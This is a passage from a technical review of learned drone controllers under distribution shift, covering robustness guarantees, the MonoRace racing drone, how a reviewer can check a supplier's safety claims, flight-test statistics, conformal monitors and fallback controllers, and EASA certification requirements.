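In two of the four cases, constant adaptation was worse than none. The selective method was best in all four, but the choice of pulses may have favoured it. The pulses lasted 0.06 to 0.12 seconds, and the short memory covers 0.1 seconds at a time step of 0.02 seconds. A half-second gust would fill that memory, and the method would probably treat it as a lasting change.

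Ignoring a pulse keeps it from corrupting the learned model, but the force still pushes the drone. Each pulse peaked at 10 m/s² along each axis, or 10 N for a 1 kg drone, and a hard error bound would have to include all of it. A bound on the product of force and duration would be more useful here. A 0.1-second pulse at that peak changes the speed along each axis by 1 m/s, which the drone can correct high above the floor but not just before touchdown.

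### A layered design with a certificate

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia et al., 2025) combines two methods that deal with different causes of distribution shift. The upper layer learns to copy an expert controller. Small errors in the copy can take the robot to states the expert never visited, where its errors may grow. Taylor Series Imitation Learning reduces this effect by training the copy to match both the expert's command and how that command changes with the state. Suppose an expert adds 5 N of thrust for each 1 m/s of excess descent speed. A copy trained only to match the commands from perfect landings could match them all and still add no thrust when the drone falls too fast. Training it to match the rate of 5 N per m/s as well teaches it the correction.

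The lower layer, L1 distributionally robust adaptive control, compensates for wind and model errors. At short intervals, it compares the measured motion with a prediction, infers the force that would explain the difference, and passes the correction through a low-pass filter so that fast estimation does not produce abrupt commands. If the size and steepness of the unknown terms have known limits, the theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance at every moment between the distribution of the real states and that of an ideal system without the unknown forces.

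Such a certificate can be converted into a bound on crash probability, but the bound is somewhat loose. If the average displacement is at most 0.01 m/s, at most 5% of landings can be more than 0.2 m/s faster than their ideal counterparts. If the root-mean-square displacement is at most 0.01 m/s, that share falls to at most 0.25%. When a landing plan keeps the ideal landing speed 0.2 m/s below the speed that would cause a crash, the same percentage is an upper bound on the crash probability.

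This result is mainly theoretical, so it adds no flight speed to the comparison. The simulations above include two controllers that combine an L1 estimator with a predictive planner, with mixed results. In Tan and Tzoumas's tests, the error was 0.017 m with brief pulses and 1.9 m after the lasting jump. Those versions did not have the certificate, and their results show that an L1 estimator alone does not ensure accurate tracking.

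### MonoRace

No theorem covers the fastest of these drones. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the 966 g racer with which Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It reached 28.2 m/s (about 100 km/h) and beat three human world champions. The work appeared in *Science Robotics* on 14 October 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*).

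A neural network with three layers of 64 neurons sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It receives the drone's estimated position, speed, attitude and rotor speeds, and the position of the next gates. The estimate comes from a single camera and motion sensors. The paper describes a map of the gates that the drone uses to locate itself, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* states that the drone had no preloaded map of the course.

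The team handled shift by *domain randomization*. They trained the network in simulation on a different drone in every run, drawing 30 physical constants, such as thrust and drag coefficients, at random around their measured values. Most constants varied by up to 50% either way for the most reliable network, while the ranges for the fastest network were 15% to 50%. The drone completed its fastest lap even though the measured forces sometimes differed from the nominal model by more than 30%.

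This is effectively an ambiguity set, though training over it optimizes average rather than worst-case performance. A box with 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and random draws almost never land near one. When the team tested each network on 100 simulated drones with all constants varied by up to 30%, about 90% of runs succeeded. Simulated lap times predicted real ones well, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator omitted errors in the camera-based position estimate.

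The randomization also misses some shifts. The simulator's thrust formula has no term for height, so the ground effect could enter only as an error in the thrust coefficient, which stays fixed during each run. Training therefore included drones whose thrust was a third too strong throughout a run, but none whose thrust rose by a third in the last few centimetres above the ground.

| System | Platform | Speed | Main flight result | What the authors proved |
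|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1.47 kg quadrotor | Trained within ±1 m/s | 0.027 m height error over a table | Stability, if e_m is known |
| Neural-Fly | Quadrotor in a wind tunnel | Winds up to 12.1 m/s | Smaller errors than conventional controllers | Stability, if the model error and the wind's rate of change have limits |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Two 36 g quadrotors | 0.4 m/s in training | 5 cm average error | Flatness of the model |
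| Pan and colleagues | 0.26 kg and 0.6 kg quadrotors | About 1 to 2 m/s | Recovery within 10 to 15 s | Nothing about error or stability |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.19 kg quadrotor | 7.3 m/s | Speed more than tripled in 100 s | Nothing about error or stability |
| Bahnam and colleagues | 0.97 kg racer | 28.2 m/s | Won against three champions | Nothing about error or stability |

### Do guarantees cost speed?

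The table suggests that proofs slow drones down, and the tube calculation supports this. A gate on the Abu Dhabi track has a 1.5 m opening, which leaves the drone roughly 0.6 m for error on either side of the centre. With the gains used throughout (K = 5 and Λ = 2), the position error can reach e_m/10 metres, so the model error e_m must stay below 6 N. MonoRace can produce about 66 N of thrust, seven times its weight. If the model may be wrong by 30%, its error at full thrust could reach 20 N. Keeping the error below 6 N would limit the thrust to about twice the drone's weight, and the drone would take level corners at roughly half the speed.

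A stiffer controller would reduce this penalty. With K = 20, the same calculation permits an e_m of 24 N and full thrust. But the proof also requires spare thrust for corrections. A drone flying as fast as it physically can has none, so it would have to slow down somewhat to have a guarantee of this kind.

The Delft team's own networks, which come without proofs, show a similar trade-off. The most reliable one finished 38 of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds to fly the two laps, while the fastest took about 16. The difference in time can't be attributed to robustness alone, because the slower network was also trained with narrower gates and with no reward for exceeding 10 m/s.

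The other explanation is that a guarantee is of little use in racing. In the main event, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted. The winning network completed 5 of its 7 flights. At that rate, a team would finish at least once in four attempts 99% of the time, but a delivery drone that had to land safely four times in a row would succeed only 26% of the time. Even the most reliable network would complete ten flights in a row only 29% of the time. The knockout races were just as forgiving. The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the three human opponents in their races against MonoRace, or for either drone in the final.

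*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), which describes another entry in the same competition, reports a top speed of 43 km/h in the main event, less than half of MonoRace's, and lists no theorem among its contributions. This is further evidence against blaming proofs for slow flight, since design differences can evidently halve a drone's speed even when no guarantee is involved. The slow flights with proofs were also slow by choice, because their tasks were precise landing and formation flight.

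A bound on the force model would not have prevented the winning network's two crashes either. In both, hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the drone could no longer estimate its own motion accurately. The team then had the drone switch to accelerations predicted by its physical model whenever these differed from the sensor's readings by more than 22 m/s², and the next three flights succeeded. This fix makes the position estimate depend on the force model too, so a guarantee for this drone would have to bound the errors in the estimate and the model together.

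For now, the tolerance for crashes explains more of the speed gap than the proofs do, because none of the systems with proofs was designed to race. Researchers could measure how much a guarantee slows a drone by flying the same drone around the same track twice, once with a racing network alone and once with that network behind a safety filter with a stated e_m, but none of these teams has done so.

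## Checking a claimed guarantee before and during deployment

A reviewer has to decide whether a claimed guarantee is enough to let a drone fly. The reviewer usually did not build the system and receives the claim, a proof, some flight data and the code. By asking a few questions, the reviewer can identify a weak claim before anyone plans a flight test.

### Five questions for the reviewer

1. Which shifts does the ambiguity set contain? The supplier should list every change the drone may meet, such as speed, payload, wind, wear or a new controller, and mark the ones the proof covers.
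2. Which premises did the supplier measure, which did they estimate, and which do they only assume? A scale measures a payload and a classifier estimates a support ratio. A Lipschitz constant at speeds nobody has flown is an assumption unless a bench test supports it.
3. Does the code use the proven bound or a substitute? Liu and colleagues proved one limit and flew their simulated drone with another, so the reviewer should find the line of code that sets e_m. The proof also needs reading, since theirs had gaps.
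4. Does the stated probability apply to one control step, one flight or the drone's whole life?
5. Is that probability an average over all the calibration sets the supplier might have collected, or does it hold for the one they did collect?

### An invented claim

Suppose a supplier claims that the force model of the 1 kg drone has an error below 0.8 N, with 99% probability, on landings at descent speeds up to 1.2 m/s, with or without a 0.2 kg payload. With the gain of 0.41, this gives a tube 0.33 m/s wide, so the supplier plans touchdowns at 0.65 m/s. The evidence is a log of flights at up to 1 m/s without a payload, the repaired distance bound, and a test on held-out records.

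The distance bound covers the faster descents but not the payload. If the nominal model keeps the old mass, the residual force changes by 2 N, more than twice the claimed limit. Correcting the mass is not enough, because at a height of a quarter of a rotor diameter, the 2 N of extra thrust adds 0.65 N of ground effect, which a model without thrust as an input cannot predict.

The supplier took the Lipschitz constant of 2 N per 1 m/s from the steepest slope in the log, so it is only an assumption above 1 m/s. With that constant, the proven bound at 1.2 m/s is 1.1 N. If the true constant is 5, the bound is 1.7 N. The code uses 0.8 N, which is twice the largest predicted standard deviation and lower than either bound. With a bound of 1.1 N, the tube is 0.45 m/s wide, so a touchdown planned at 0.65 m/s could happen at 1.1 m/s.

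The 99% comes from 20,000 held-out records of 100 landings, and 200 of those records exceeded 0.8 N. The number of landings that stayed within the limit could be as high as 99, if all 200 records came from one landing, or as low as zero, if every landing had two. The supplier therefore has to count the landings that exceeded the limit. Even a 1% chance per landing makes an exceedance almost certain within 1,000 landings.

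Suppose the supplier now scores 99 whole landings and uses the largest score as the bound. On average over calibration sets, this bound covers 99% of future landings. But there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that this set covers less than 99%, and a 5% chance that it covers less than 97%. A reviewer who has to approve one drone should therefore count on 97% coverage.

The reviewer can reject this claim and still approve a narrower one. With no payload and all descents below 1 m/s, the distance bound is 0.5 N and the tube is 0.21 m/s wide. A touchdown planned at 0.65 m/s then passes, as long as the planned descent speed never exceeds 0.79 m/s.

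### What flight tests can prove

If these questions reveal no flaw in a claim, the reviewer can test the claim on shifts absent from the supplier's data. The model, the controller and e_m have to stay fixed during the tests, and the reviewer should write down the predicted limit before each flight.

The test team can raise the descent speed beyond the highest logged value in steps of 0.1 m/s, using a tether that stops the drone well above the floor at first and then lower each time. It can test payloads with masses between and beyond the logged ones, and mount some of them off centre. It can test wind by running a fan from several directions and also switching it on in mid-descent, because a drone that copes with steady wind may still fail in a gust. Some flights should combine shifts, because a heavy drone uses more thrust to brake and has less left to correct for a gust.

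In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests a way to check coverage. The applicant divides the range of each operating parameter into bands and counts the data points in every combination. Five bands of height, five of speed, three payloads and four winds make 300 combinations. One landing passes through several heights and speeds but usually has one payload and one wind, so testing each pairing of payload and wind even once takes 12 landings. EASA also warns that changing the model after a failed test may invalidate the test set, in which case the team has to collect a new one.

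A series of flights without a failure gives a statistical upper bound on a drone's failure rate. If each flight fails independently with probability p, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, n failure-free flights rule out a failure rate of p or higher at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes 2,995 failure-free flights.

| Failure rate ruled out | Failure-free landings needed | Time at one landing every two minutes |
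|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 11 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 11,400 years |

The team has to fix the number of flights in advance, because a team that restarts the count after every crash will eventually reach 2,995 flights in a row without one, however unsafe the drone is. If the team wants to allow for one failure, it needs about 4,740 flights to rule out the same failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

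The result also applies only to the mix of conditions flown. Suppose 30 of the 2,995 flights had gusts. Thirty flights without a failure show only that the failure rate in gusts is below about 10%. If the drone later meets gusts on half its flights, its overall failure rate could be nearly 5%.

For large aeroplanes, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Tests alone cannot establish such a rate, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years to demonstrate it, and any change to the software would restart the count. As EASA explains, regulators do not put a number on the reliability of conventional software. They require a disciplined development process and a system design that limits the effect of any remaining errors.

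Testing the premises of a proof takes far fewer flights than testing for crashes. Suppose the model's error exceeds e_m on 1 landing in 20, and 1 in 50 of those landings ends in a crash. The crash rate is then 1 in 1,000, and a team needs 2,995 landings for a 95% chance of seeing a crash, but only 59 for the same chance of seeing an error above e_m. One such error is enough to refute the claim. The reviewer should therefore ask for the largest model error on every test flight, including the successful ones.

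### Monitors and fallback controllers

Some shifts will appear only after approval. The simplest way to monitor for them is an *out-of-distribution detector*, which raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. For the landing drone, it could measure the distance from the current height and speed to the nearest logged state. EASA expects such checks to be fairly simple when there are few inputs and much harder with images. For images, it suggests training a separate model to recognise unfamiliar data.

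The alarm threshold trades false alarms against delay. If the detector flags the most unusual 1% of normal records, it raises a false alarm about once a second at 100 records a second. Requiring ten flags in a row makes false alarms much rarer but delays every true alarm by 0.1 s. The detector also misses any change that doesn't affect height or speed, such as a payload or a chipped propeller, so the drone has to monitor the model's errors as well.

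Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a monitor for the premise of conformal prediction, that new flights come from the same distribution as the calibration flights. It works like a gambler who bets against this premise. In the basic version, each landing's largest error gets a p-value, the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large (with ties broken at random). If the premise holds, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each landing by

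1 + ε·(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. A gambler who expects larger errors picks ε = −1, which multiplies the wealth by up to 1.5 when p is small. While the premise holds, the average factor is 1 for any choice of ε. The probability that the wealth *ever* reaches c is then at most 1/c. An alarm at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the drone flies.

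This monitor can stop a drone from flying for weeks with a worn rotor, but it reacts too slowly to prevent the first bad landing. Even if every landing gives the smallest possible p-value, the wealth takes twelve landings to reach 100, since 1.5¹¹ is 86 and 1.5¹² is 130. If a payload only pushes every error above the old median, a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and always picks ε = −1 needs about 21 landings. The paper's gambler divides the wealth among the three choices of ε, so it usually takes longer. Betting on every control step would shorten the minimum delay to 0.12 s, but the limit on false alarms would no longer hold, because neighbouring errors resemble each other even when nothing has changed.

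The full method weights past scores to adapt to mild covariate shifts, and it runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. If the main alarm goes off while the inputs look normal, the relation between state and force has probably changed, and the engineer should check the payload and rotors. If the inputs have shifted too, the drone has probably left the region its data cover. When the scores are weighted, the limit on false alarms holds only if the density ratios are correct. Earlier versions of the paper omitted an assumption that the theory needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, so a reviewer should check which version a supplier used.

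After an alarm, the drone needs something safer to do. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested a switch between a fast and a cautious driving policy in a highway simulation. A network predicted how close the nearest car would come, and an adaptive conformal rule estimated how wrong the prediction might be. When the two together exceeded a threshold, the cautious policy took over. They also trained a single policy that received the conformal estimate as an input.

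All training took place at 20 to 30 m/s. The table gives the average speed and the average time before a collision, with runs capped at 40 seconds.

| Permitted speed | Fast policy alone | Single policy with the estimate | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 m/s | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 20 to 40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
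| 20 to 50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

Switching worked mainly because it kept the car at speeds used in training. At the same collision frequency, it also allowed faster driving than switches based on other uncertainty estimates, such as disagreement between five networks. Switching did not prevent every collision, and it reduced speed by about a sixth even in familiar conditions.

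The theorem behind it limits the share of prediction misses in any window of W steps to α + 11/W, if the step size is a tenth of the largest possible score. In a two-second landing with 200 steps and α = 10%, that permits 31 misses, which could all occur in a row in the last 0.3 s before touchdown. Wu and colleagues warn that a run of severe violations can drive a system away faster than an adaptive rule can respond. Huang and colleagues also assume that the cautious policy eventually makes the predictions more accurate, as slowing down usually does.

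A landing drone has little time to detect a problem and switch to a fallback controller. Suppose it descends at 1.2 m/s and the detector takes 0.1 s to raise an alarm. The fallback controller then brakes with the full 15 N of thrust, but the force may be 1.1 N lower than predicted. The drone drops 0.12 m before the alarm and another 0.18 m while it stops. If detection starts below about 0.3 m, the drone cannot stop before it reaches the ground. Most of the ground effect occurs below that height, where only a bound established in advance can help.

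### What aviation authorities ask for

A 1 kg drone landing indoors would hardly need certification, but a larger one carrying goods over people might. Most of the European requirements for the larger drone's learned components are still drafts. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with a person. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. A drone that lands itself would count as advanced automation. Consultation on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026.

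Alongside this guidance, EASA proposed a first set of formal specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) still described the agency as moving toward such requirements.

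The joint industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is also unfinished. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting it. In August 2025, according to the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026, and a study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

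The first issue will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models trained on labelled data before flight and then fixed. It will exclude the two most critical of aviation's five development assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA's concept paper excludes the same two levels and any model that keeps learning in operation, but it allows learning from unlabelled data where a failure would have only minor effects. MAA (2025), a Military Aviation Authority notice for British military aircraft, similarly recommends that early uses of learned models keep the models fixed and within a defined domain.

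These limits rule out the in-flight retraining used by Pan et al. and Ren et al. A supplier could still use safe exploration during development and submit the final, frozen model. EASA's ban covers "adaptive learning", but Neural-Fly is harder to classify because it adapts a few coefficients while its network stays fixed.

**Operating domain.** EASA asks the applicant to define the conditions for which the model is designed and to show that the data represent them. The system must also detect inputs outside this domain and remain safe when it receives them. A proof of strict extrapolation therefore cannot replace flight data. A supplier who wants to include descents at 1.2 m/s in the domain has to collect flight data at that speed. The distance bound would be useful just outside the domain. If the domain ends at 1 m/s and a gust pushes the drone to 1.2 m/s, the bound limits the model's error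 until the fallback controller has slowed the drone down.

**Generalisation evidence.** EASA also asks for a numerical bound on the difference between error in development and in operation. It concedes that bounds based on a model's complexity are often too loose for neural networks. One formula in its paper uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. With a dimension of 10,000 and a million independent samples, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error rate in operation is at most 23 percentage points higher than in development. Lowering that limit to 1 point takes about 1.2 billion samples. A separate test set gives the same limit with about 15,000 independent samples, because the bound then does not depend on the model's complexity.

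The repaired version of Liu and colleagues' average bound would fit this requirement in form, and it allows for covariate shift. But it is loose, and EASA warns that such bounds limit only average errors. A conformal bound on the worst error in each landing would be more useful to the safety assessment, as long as the calibration flights used the final controller.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulation yet specifies the tools or methods for meeting EASA's objectives. A supplier can therefore submit a proof as evidence, but the reviewer has no standard procedure for judging it.

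**Monitoring.** The applicant must choose in advance which data to record and which thresholds would show that a design assumption, including any about distribution shift, no longer holds. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggests asking how the operator will detect data drift and declining performance. A monitor like WATCH suits this purpose because a delay of a dozen landings is acceptable when deciding whether a fleet may keep flying. Adaptive conformal bounds are less suitable because a long-run average is weak evidence about the next landing.

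Limits on criticality also affect how the supplier can use a safety filter. If a filter written as conventional software keeps the drone safe whatever the network commands, an error in the network has less serious consequences, so the network may need only a lower assurance level. The landing filter described earlier is not independent of the learned model, because it uses the learned force to calculate the minimum thrust. To make it independent, the supplier would have to remove the learned force from the filter and cover the whole ground effect with e_m. That requires a limit from physics or bench tests and usually a slower landing.
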